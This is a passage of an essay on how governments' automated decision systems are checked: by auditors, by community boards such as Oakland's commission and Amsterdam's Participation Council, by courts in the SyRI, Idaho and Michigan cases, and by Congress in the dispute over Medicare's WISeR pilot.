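| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension applications | Failed; weak IT controls |

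Appeals would probably not have uncovered most of this. Someone whose passport photograph the software rejects can send another one, but she cannot discover that the responsible office is unable to check whether the software rejects some groups more often. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A pensioner would have no reason to suspect this, although an intruder could corrupt her pension records.

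The results also suggest that automation can be controlled, since the driver testing system makes a serious decision partly by itself and still passed. But passing meant only that an organisation met the basic requirements, and the audit does not report how many people received a wrong decision. Switching an algorithm off also has drawbacks, according to the audit. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

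The Court could not order anyone to change. The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action. The police and the migration service responded less willingly. The Court called their response "particularly worrying" and asked their minister to intervene (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

Two years later the Court looked at AI across central government. It counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tried out, and found that officials had not properly assessed the risks of about half, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. These results show that the Court's framework, available since 2021, had not become routine practice. They don't show whether the six systems that failed had improved, because the Court was looking at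 a wider and different group. That July the Dutch data protection authority had warned that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms, as reported in DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### A finding the public cannot check

A British case shows what a rights body can learn through access, and how little of it may reach the public. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments for people waiting for their first benefit payment. In July 2025, after the National Audit Office (NAO) had raised the risk of bias, DWP published a detailed fairness analysis for the first time. It showed that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, according to the NAO's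 *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An earlier internal analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request, had also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, examined whether the model disadvantaged people because of their nationality. DWP showed IMA staff classified information about the model, partly during a visit. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model and that the citizens it protects faced no greater risk of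 disadvantage. The IMA closed the matter in August 2026 without further action and said it could not publish the details.

This and the finding that the model over-referred non-UK nationals may both be true. A model can select more people from one group without data on who belongs to it, if something it does use is more common in that group. The IMA's conclusion also covered only some non-UK nationals. The IMA may have had good evidence that they were treated fairly, but nobody outside can check it, and part of its assurance came from DWP's own assessment. Secrecy has a purpose, since publishing the risk factors could help fraudsters, but publishing referral rates for each group would reveal much less.

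An oversight body with access to the whole system can also ask whether the tool is worth having, which an appeal cannot do. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* records 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. Parliament can weigh that modest saving against the extra checks on older people and foreigners only because somebody collected figures on both.

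### Ignored, understaffed, captured or late

Critics point out that most of these bodies can only recommend. The Dutch police could disagree with the Court of Audit and carry on, and oversight bodies in Australia failed to stop Robodebt. Defenders reply that a public finding gives parliament, courts and the press something to act on. The NAO keeps a public tracker of every recommendation it has made since April 2019, so ignored recommendations are easier to spot, and HMRC accepted all of the NAO's recommendations on child benefit. Their argument is strongest where a minister must later explain what happened, and weak for someone like Jane, who received £250 after her first successful complaint and then faced another review.

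Resources are a harder problem. The Court audited nine algorithms, a small number compared with the 433 AI systems it later counted. Local government gets even less attention. Only a few local audit institutions in the Netherlands look into AI, and only sporadically, according to the data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). One of them, in Rotterdam, warned in 2021 that the city's welfare fraud score might rely on gender and neighbourhood. The magazine Compact reported that an opposition MP raised the warning in parliament, but the minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because such inquiries were up to the municipalities.

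Oversight bodies can stretch their budgets by making agencies do the routine testing. The Dutch authority recommends random samples for systems that profile people. If officials check only the people a model selects, they find errors only among those people, and the results appear to confirm the model. Checking some people at random as well shows how common errors are among everyone else. An agency can do this as part of its normal work, and the auditor then only has to examine the results and how the agency drew the sample.

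Overseers are most easily captured, meaning they come to serve those they should be watching, when the two share staff or money. DWP has admitted that people who audited the quality of its benefit assessment reports were seconded from the private companies that carry out the assessments, according to Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes 'outrageous' revelation* (2026). Those auditors worked for DWP, not an independent body, which supports the usual reply that overseers need their own staff, a budget from parliament and protection from dismissal. But legal protection can fail, as it did in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single evening without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

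Oversight bodies often investigate only after people have been harmed, as the NAO did with child benefit, and the Dutch audit covered only systems already in use. Requiring evidence before launch would help but may not be enough, since a review board had backed HMRC's scheme. Even a late finding can lead the agency to re-decide all affected cases, which a prompt appeal cannot do.

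## The case for community control

An auditor may find that a network of licence plate cameras reads plates accurately, keeps its data secure and is worth the money, but residents may still not want the police to have a record of where they drive. Supporters of community control argue that the people who will live under a system should decide whether it exists and on what terms, and that neither appeals nor expert audits let them do so. A tribunal takes the system as given, and an auditor mostly measures it against requirements that someone else chose.

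The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes this case about police surveillance. It complains that agency executives often choose the technology in secret, after hearing only from the companies selling it. It favours laws that let a community decide, through its elected legislators, whether to accept a technology or reject it altogether. This differs from the argument that some systems should never be built, because a community could choose to accept them.

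### Boards that hear, advise or block

Officials use the word "participation" for very different arrangements. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks them on eight rungs by how much power they give citizens. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, citizens do not really participate. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people can hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens have increasing power over the decision. Arnstein thought participation without a transfer of power frustrated the powerless and let officials claim to have considered every side.

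Arnstein's ladder helps sort the bodies that review government systems. Some only receive information. New York City's council can require the police to report their surveillance tools but can do nothing more about them, according to *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020). Many review boards with public members can advise, which puts them on the placation rung. An elected council usually holds the power to block a system. Arnstein might have counted such a council among the power-holders, so whether its vote amounts to community control depends on how well it represents the people under surveillance.

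### How a surveillance ordinance works

Some American cities and counties have passed local laws on "community control over police surveillance". The fullest versions have five steps.

1. A department that wants a new technology writes a report on its likely impact and a policy for its use. Most of the laws require both, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from an association of American defence lawyers.
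2. The public sees the documents. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council must discuss them at an open meeting, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* explains.
3. In some cities, a board with public members reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission does this, and the city council then makes the final decision, according to the magazine Cities Today.
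4. The elected council approves or rejects the technology.
5. Each year the department reports on how it used the technology. In Oakland the report goes to the commission and then to the council, as the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission meeting agenda packet* (2025) sets out. San Diego's council can use its yearly review to change or cancel its approval.

The procedure has gaps. Oakland's ordinance makes an exception for emergencies ("exigent circumstances"), and Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, note that the law's organisers immediately saw it as a way for agencies to evade review. Companies may also require police departments not to disclose information about their products. Fewer than half of the 14 local measures in Fidler's study dealt with these nondisclosure agreements, and only three banned them. Most such legislation also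 failed to manage automated decision systems, such as predictive policing software, according to *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019).

Fidler found active oversight in seven of the 14 places, meaning that they were reviewing purchases, revising policies or publishing reports. She found none in four, which tended to be small, so their police may have had little new technology to review. Two others had acted too recently to judge, and she could not verify what had happened in Nashville. Her figures do not show how often a review changed the outcome, but some reviews changed the terms of use. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had all required departments to revise their policies.

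### Licence plate cameras in Oakland and San Diego

Both cities have used cameras from Flock Safety, whose software reads passing vehicles' license plates and stores them in a database that police can search. The cameras affect everyone who drives past, but few drivers receive a decision they could appeal.

Oakland's commission has struggled to get the information it needs. In May 2021 a council committee ordered the police to hand over reports and audits on their license plate readers. By August the police had still not produced all the documents, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021).

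In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a new Flock contract because of privacy concerns, and a council committee then split 2–2, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. The full council still approved the contract 7–1 that December. KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reported that the contract would run for two years and cost $2.2 million, and that the police wanted to add 40 cameras to the about 300 already in use.

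The commission lost, but the ordinance still forced the police to disclose how they used the cameras. According to a local reporter interviewed in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the police's annual report showed about 638 million plate captures in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day. Dozens of other agencies had been able to search them. The reporter also found that the city had still not signed the contract eight months after the vote, and nobody seemed to know why. The extra cameras had therefore not gone up.

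San Diego has had two disputes over surveillance cameras. The first was over streetlights with cameras and sensors, on which the city agreed to spend $30 million about a decade ago. Its sustainability department promoted them as a way to measure traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group opposed to the cameras. After a public backlash in 2020, the mayor ordered staff to switch off the cameras until the city had a surveillance ordinance, Cities Today reported.

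Under that ordinance the police later put up 500 new cameras with Flock plate readers. The council approved the Flock contract in 2023 and renewed its support several times, most recently in June 2026. By October one supporter, Stephen Whitburn, had changed sides because families feared that immigration agents were using the cameras. On 12 November news broke that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim he was allegedly in a relationship with. The council president brought the annual review forward from December, and four days later the council voted 7–0 to end the use of plate readers, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a copy of a public radio report.

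The police said they had used the readers in six internal investigations and that their policy allowed it, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). If the policy did allow this, an auditor checking compliance would have found nothing wrong. The council could still object, because its job was to decide whether the city still wanted the system. The scheduled review let it act quickly, although the news that changed the last votes came from the press. The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw its approval of the streetlight cameras but kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

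By noon the next day, almost every officer had lost access to the system. The city began arranging for Flock to erase the data, except for what the police had already saved as evidence. This remedy went further than most appeals could, and it covered people who had never complained.

### What other councils decided

Richmond and Santa Cruz, in California, had shut down their Flock cameras shortly before Oakland's vote in 2025. In August 2026, the city council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to stop using plate readers after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). In September, the council in Albany, California, rejected a new contract even though it would have reduced the number of cameras. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) attributes the decision to worries about privacy and surveillance, particularly of immigrants.

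That month Sheboygan, Wisconsin, voted unanimously to end its contract (Kim, 2026, *Sheboygan Common Council Unanimously votes to end Flock Camera Contract*). Newburgh, New York, did the same after months of argument that Guerra described as emotional (2026, *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*). In December the council president of Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on Christmas Day (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

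Other places kept the cameras. Alameda County, which includes Oakland, voted 3–2 in June 2026 to extend its contract, as KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026) reports. San Francisco tightened its rules on their use in October. The city said the new safeguards would prevent misuse, but similar existing laws had not prevented questionable searches. A privacy advocate told Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, that the changes were for show. The contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock* (2026).

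These local reports show that a council can realistically refuse a system, and can use an ordinary contract renewal to reconsider one. They cannot show how often councils refuse, because they are not a national count. In San Diego and Albany, much of the worry was about who might use the data, which more accurate cameras would not have addressed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes how the city tried to build a fair and open welfare fraud model that would avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems, whose biased algorithms had harmed innocent people. Amsterdam spent three years on research and development, and it consulted representatives of welfare claimants before testing the model on real applications.

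The model, called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), labelled each application for social assistance as worth investigating or not. It was trained on past applications to recognise which patterns in 15 data points tended to go with a need for further investigation. An employee then checked the label, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that staff could see what had raised someone's score.

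The city then had to check whether the model treated groups fairly. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical commentary by a technology blogger, reports that the model first flagged migrants and men unfairly, then erred against Dutch nationals and women after the developers reweighted the training data (gave some past cases more influence than others). The city reported only that the bias analysis after the pilot was inconclusive, so on either account it could not show that the model was fair.

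At the end of 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest group representatives who advised the city on welfare. They explained the model's purpose, its data and the bias analysis, and answered questions. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

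In response, the developers removed variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, and went ahead with the pilot. Arnstein would have called this placation, because the Participation Council had told the city to stop and the city treated its advice as a list of improvements. Removing year of birth could address the complaint about age, but not the complaint that the whole exercise was too intrusive for what it would find.

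The pilot ran from April to August 2023. According to the city's evaluation, the model appeared to work better than the old method and sent fewer sound applications for investigation. An article from the Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the team's approach. But the evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated.

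In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the developers had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the project enough to justify that risk. Later that month the alderman in charge, Groot Wassink, stopped further development because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Two parties on the city council asked for a technical session to examine the model and the evaluation, and the session took place in March 2024. On 17 April the council agreed with the alderman's decision.

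The city presents this as a success for participation, since the council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. That is partly fair, because the advice changed the model before the pilot and the project did end. But the city took 20 months to do what the Participation Council had advised, and did so only after an outside expert had recommended the same thing. The alderman's stated reason was discrimination, so it is unclear whether he would have stopped a model that had passed its bias tests. If not, the objection about intrusion had little influence. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

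Ending the model may also have had a downside. Officials still have to choose which applications to investigate, and Smart Check was meant partly to reduce bias in those choices. If the city's evaluation was right about false positives, going back to the old method meant more needless investigations. A community may reasonably accept that, but someone should explain it to them before they decide.

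### A police ethics committee in the West Midlands

An ethics committee has reviewed the data tools of police in England's West Midlands since 2019. Its members include academics, lay people and police representatives, and it has considered projects such as a system for forecasting the risk of reoffending. The committee can only advise and has no budget of its own. The chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner decide what goes ahead. The committee meets in private but publishes most of its papers.

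Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, evaluated the committee using 26 interviews and its documents. The committee's advice led developers to adjust their tools, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*, and one officer said that attending had made them aware of issues they had not understood. Oswald and colleagues concluded that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible, but only if it has a clear function and visible support from police leadership. They said it also needs genuine community representation and officers who can explain how they would use each tool.

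Marion Oswald chairs the committee, so the study partly evaluated her own work, though she had seven co-authors. It is better evidence that advice can improve a tool than that advice can stop one. According to the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *Annual Report 2024/25*, the committee has continued under a new name and now also considers large language models.

### Who speaks for the community

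Arnstein listed some objections to community control but still advocated it, as the American Planning Association's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* notes. One obvious objection is that a board may not represent the community. In Oakland, four commissioners opposed a contract that seven elected council members then supported. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among the contract's supporters. The company had an interest in publicising this support, but the list is a fair reminder that some residents disagree with privacy campaigners. The people who attend public hearings are also not a random sample of residents.

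If the board only advises, elected politicians can correct for this, as Oakland's council arguably did. Another answer is to choose members by lot. In a citizens' jury, organisers randomly select a small group of residents who roughly match the local population, give them time to question experts, and ask them for a verdict. The jurors are more representative than volunteers, but they have only as much power as the officials who convened them allow.

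Critics also doubt whether members of the public can judge complex software. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's commission, told Government Technology that a board of privacy specialists gives a city quick access to knowledge that its politicians lack. Appointing specialists is a good answer, but it makes the first problem worse, since they are even less typical of the population. Departments also learn by having to write impact reports. Expertise may matter less than critics think. In Amsterdam, for example, the Participation Council identified specific variables that could discriminate after a detailed briefing, and the developers removed them.

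Pandey and Saxena raise the more serious worry that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without influencing it. They argue that agencies record participation in forms such as attendance counts and coded comments. These records easily accommodate a suggestion about where to put a camera but not a demand for no cameras, so the strongest objections tend to disappear. They examined 22 documents about three American systems. In Detroit, a fully documented process on police cameras produced no change, and Tawana Petty, who had organised for years against the city's use of facial recognition, called herself "beyond exhausted". In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the problem began when the county bought and designed a child welfare screening tool before consulting anyone.

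They found that participation in Oakland had partly escaped this trap, though they think the trap can move to another part of government instead of disappearing. Three selected cases cannot show how common the trap is, but Allegheny County's experience suggests that a board has to meet before the agency commits itself. Even a good local process may not last. Pandey and Saxena report that some jurisdictions have moved to override local review altogether.

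The hardest problem for the democratic view is that a majority may vote for a system whose harms fall on a minority. Welfare claimants are a small share of most electorates, and many of the immigrants who feared San Diego's cameras could not vote. Supporters can reply that minorities at least get a public forum and a date by which the council must act. In San Diego, a coalition of civil rights, immigrant rights and privacy groups used both and won. But it had been campaigning since the first set of cameras, and people with fewer allies may not be able to sustain such a long campaign.

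Fidler recommends local oversight in addition to the courts. Eight of the 14 measures she studied give residents a limited right to sue to enforce the procedure. This helps residents when their council ignores the procedure, but not when it follows the procedure and makes a decision they oppose.

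## The case for courts, information requests and legislatures

Supporters of courts and legislatures argue that agencies mostly give up a faulty system when someone outside can force them to. Oversight bodies may lack that power, since a city council can overrule its privacy commission and a department can accept an auditor's report and change very little. Supporters also argue that affected people get access to outside power by acting together. A legal charity acting for 4,000 people with the same complaint can pay a statistician to examine the formula behind their care budgets, which a disabled man whose budget falls by a few thousand dollars cannot afford to do alone.

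### What each route can order

| Route | Who can start it | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | A person or group with enough of a stake in the matter | Cancel a decision, declare a rule unlawful or stop its use | The court usually sends the decision back to the agency instead of making it |
| Class action | One or a few people, for everyone with the same claim | Money for the whole group, and often a change of practice | A judge must agree that the claims are similar enough |
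| Representative complaint | An organisation, for the people it speaks for | Whatever the court or regulator that hears it can order | Some countries require a named person's authorisation |
| Freedom of information suit | Anyone whose request for records an agency has refused or ignored | Release of the records | Leaves the decision and the system as they are |
| Legislative repeal | Members of the legislature | End a programme, its legal basis or its funding | Needs a majority, and often the signature of a president or governor |

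Class actions are well suited to challenging automated systems because these systems usually apply the same formula or code to everyone, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. If a judge accepts that the claims share enough common questions, one ruling can cover people who never came to court.

European countries rely more on organisations. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and lets each country decide whether such bodies may also act without anyone's authorisation. Dutch law lets an association sue to protect other people's interests on any subject, not only data protection. Letting organisations act without authorisation helps when people don't know that a system has singled them out.

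### Three systems in court

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch authorities combine records on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. They used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The law did not require the authorities to tell people that the system had flagged them, so hardly anyone could have challenged it alone. In 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV later joined the case. They argued that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

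The state refused to disclose the risk model because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. That secrecy contributed to its defeat in February 2020, when the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law had too few safeguards to justify such an intrusion. Nobody outside could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government stopped using the system and did not appeal. The ruling left parliament free to pass a new law with better safeguards. In 2024 parliament passed a wider law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

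Idaho used a statistical formula to set the yearly care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid. After many budgets fell, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people. The state said its formula was a trade secret. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), the claimants responded by basing their case on due process. They argued that the state had given people no real opportunity to contest the cuts. They therefore did not have to prove what the right budget would have been.

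In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked cuts until the state gave people proper reasons. The lawsuit also revealed the data behind the formula and showed that the state had discarded most of its records as incomplete or implausible before building it. In 2016 the trial court ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and breached due process. Idaho agreed to replace the formula in a 2017 settlement, but had still not fully done so by 2026, according to Pi and colleagues.

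The third case was mainly about money. From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used rule-based software to detect fraud. When an employer's records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she did not answer in time, the software could find her guilty of fraud with no human involved. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took people's wages and tax refunds to collect the debt. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them.

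Grant Bauserman and two others brought a class action in 2015, claiming that the agency had taken their property without due process. The agency argued that they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, ruling that the time limit started when the agency took the money, not when it sent the notices. In 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. It did not decide whether the state had done so. The state settled for $20 million that October.

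The agency had already stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone in 2015, as the first lawsuits arrived and before any court had ruled. So *Bauserman* shows that a class action can win compensation, but it is weak evidence that judges fixed the system.

Neither Idaho's formula nor Michigan's rules involved machine learning, and lawyers could examine both. The SyRI ruling is more encouraging for people facing a model that nobody can read. European human rights law requires the state to justify an intrusion into private life, so the court ruled against the system even though it could not inspect it. Where the claimant has to prove the fault, the same secrecy would help the agency.

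### How organisations resist

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI drawn from an incident database, earlier research and the news. In each, someone had made a concrete demand of a particular organisation, often a private company. The sample favours disputes that became public, so the study can show how challenges unfold but not how often they succeed.

Four kinds of challenger started these disputes. Individuals usually acted after a specific loss, such as a reduction in care. Public interest groups supported them, or took up harms too widely spread for one person to prove. Unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before anyone had been hurt. The study also includes regulators as challengers, because some could not enforce their own decisions. Several European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, but it largely avoided paying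 because it had no office or assets in the EU.

The organisations resisted in six main ways. They denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm as the better choice, kept its workings secret, tried to block the ways people could challenge it, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Arkansas used several of these after an algorithm substantially cut home care for nearly half of recipients. Officials pointed to the people whose hours had gone up and called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors. They also argued that patients had to finish the state's own appeals before going to court, an argument the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected. The state restored benefits to individuals while resisting an audit, and abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

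Requiring people to finish their appeals before going to court should worry anyone who wants several mechanisms to work together, because an agency can use a slow appeal system to keep a systemic fault away from a judge. The law can prevent this by letting people challenge the rule itself without waiting.

Some organisations give way without a court ruling. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams in England, a statistical model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, and four days after results day the government dropped the model and used the teachers' grades. Lawyers were preparing challenges, but no court had ruled on them.

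Pi and colleagues attribute quick results like this to immediate, easily traced harm and an alternative that was easy to adopt. Here, the teachers' grades already existed. The students also received their results on the same morning, so they could see at once that they shared a problem. Benefit claimants who get separate letters over several months cannot see this at once.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

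An ongoing American dispute combines an information suit, an auditor's ruling and several attempts at repeal. Traditional Medicare, the public health insurance used mostly by people aged 65 and over, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone. Since January 2026, under a six-year pilot called WISeR, it has asked doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington to seek approval for about a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 207,500 people in those states received at least one of these services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. A doctor may skip the request, but the bill is then reviewed before Medicare pays it.

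The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired a technology company for each state to review the requests and invited the companies to use AI. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that unnecessary procedures cost money and can injure patients, and that an evaluation found no harm to quality of care or access to it when Medicare began requiring approval for some routine ambulance journeys. A clinician must review every refusal, though not every approval.

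The companies earn a share of what Medicare doesn't spend. CMS multiplies the number of refused requests that never lead to a paid claim by the average past payment for that service in the region, then deducts the share of claims Medicare would have refused anyway. If a service usually costs $2,000 and Medicare already refused 3% of claims for it, each such refusal counts as $1,940 saved. The company gets a percentage of that amount, and gets nothing for approving a request.

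CMS says it reduces this incentive by paying companies less if they have poor quality scores. EFF found from internal records that a low score costs a company only 5–10% of its payments. A company that lost 10% would break even by refusing about 11% more requests of the same value, as long as those refusals held up. CMS can also withhold all payment or end a contract, which are stronger deterrents if CMS is willing to use them.

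A company also has to give back its payment if someone wins an appeal, but few patients may get that far. Nobody can appeal a refused request. The doctor can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. To get an appeal, she has to provide the treatment anyway, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. She must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare will probably not pay. According to KFF, stimulator services cost Medicare an average of about $17,200 in 2024, so many patients could not risk having to pay for them themselves. If a patient gives up on the treatment, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its share.

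### What the records revealed

Doctors and patients soon complained of red tape, and some called the trial "horrendous", as Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Their complaints could not show how common the problems were. In March 2026 the digital rights group EFF sued CMS for its records, and in September it published about 1,000 pages of them. CMS had said that companies should answer requests within 72 hours, but one had been pending for 83 days. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, the contractor for Washington state, had refused more requests than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer had warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready.

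A second batch, released in October, contained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. It told the Arizona contractor that no decision letters had gone out. Both companies blamed the rushed start and said they had since fixed most of the problems.

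CMS was therefore already supervising its contractors when EFF sued, so the suit did not cause that supervision. The suit did produce public evidence, including the size of the quality penalty, which patients could not have learned by appealing. EFF opposes the programme's design and chose what to emphasise, but the figures come from government files. Hanson notes that the letters do not show that anyone lost care they needed. The records also left EFF with important questions about how the companies' AI works.

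The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises a study that has since compared treatment in the pilot's six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other affected services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not fall, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, and the arguments for and against WISeR both depend on this.

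### Congress tries to end it

The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to deny WISeR any funding, but the spending law that passed in February 2026 left the ban out. Congress can also cancel an agency's new rule under the Congressional Review Act, through a fast procedure that a Senate minority cannot block. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. CMS had never sent WISeR to Congress, and in December 2025 four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have done so.

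The health department argued that its announcement of WISeR was only guidance. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejected this in May because the announcement imposed new requirements on doctors and the new process could change which claims Medicare paid, even though the medical criteria stayed the same. GAO could not cancel the programme, but its opinion opened a way for Congress to repeal the rule. Brannon and Carey's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) explains that once such an opinion appears in the Congressional Record, Congress treats the rule as if the agency had submitted it.

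Eight days later, Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal WISeR, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up its resolution. The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). Even if both chambers had passed the resolution, it would have needed the signature of the president whose administration had launched the pilot.

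Some Republicans also opposed WISeR. Hanson reports that in June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had again approved a ban on funding it or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. The pilot was still operating at the start of December 2026. The temporary law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end its funding, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

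### Breadth, cost and delay

A successful lawsuit can help people who never complained, which is the main reason to accept its costs. The SyRI judgment applied to the whole country, while an appeal by one flagged resident would at best have cleared only that resident.

But the delay can be severe. The SyRI claimants waited about two years for a judgment, the Michigan claimants waited seven years for a settlement, and Idaho's claimants were still waiting for a full replacement after 14 years. The most useful protection while they wait is an interim order, like the one that blocked cuts in Idaho. Without one, people live with the faulty decision until the case ends, and a payment years later does little for someone who has already lost her home.

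Someone also has to bring the case. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages prefer large sums, and charities can take only a few cases, so both may pass over a system that takes small amounts from scattered people. Supporters of collective action reply that governments can make organising easier by publishing records without a lawsuit and letting organisations sue without first finding a victim. Both changes would have helped people flagged by SyRI, who had little chance of finding each other.

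Critics also object that unelected judges should not design public programmes, but in these cases the courts mostly avoided doing so. The Hague court did not say which fraud model the state should use, and the Idaho court did not set anyone's budget. This restraint means a lawful but harsh system can survive judicial review. Its opponents then have to persuade a legislature, where a small group of affected people may have too little support. GAO's finding on WISeR concerned only CMS's failure to send the programme to Congress, so it gave opponents a faster vote but no ruling that paying companies for refusals is wrong.

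## The case against relying on correction: refusing some systems, and the cost of procedure

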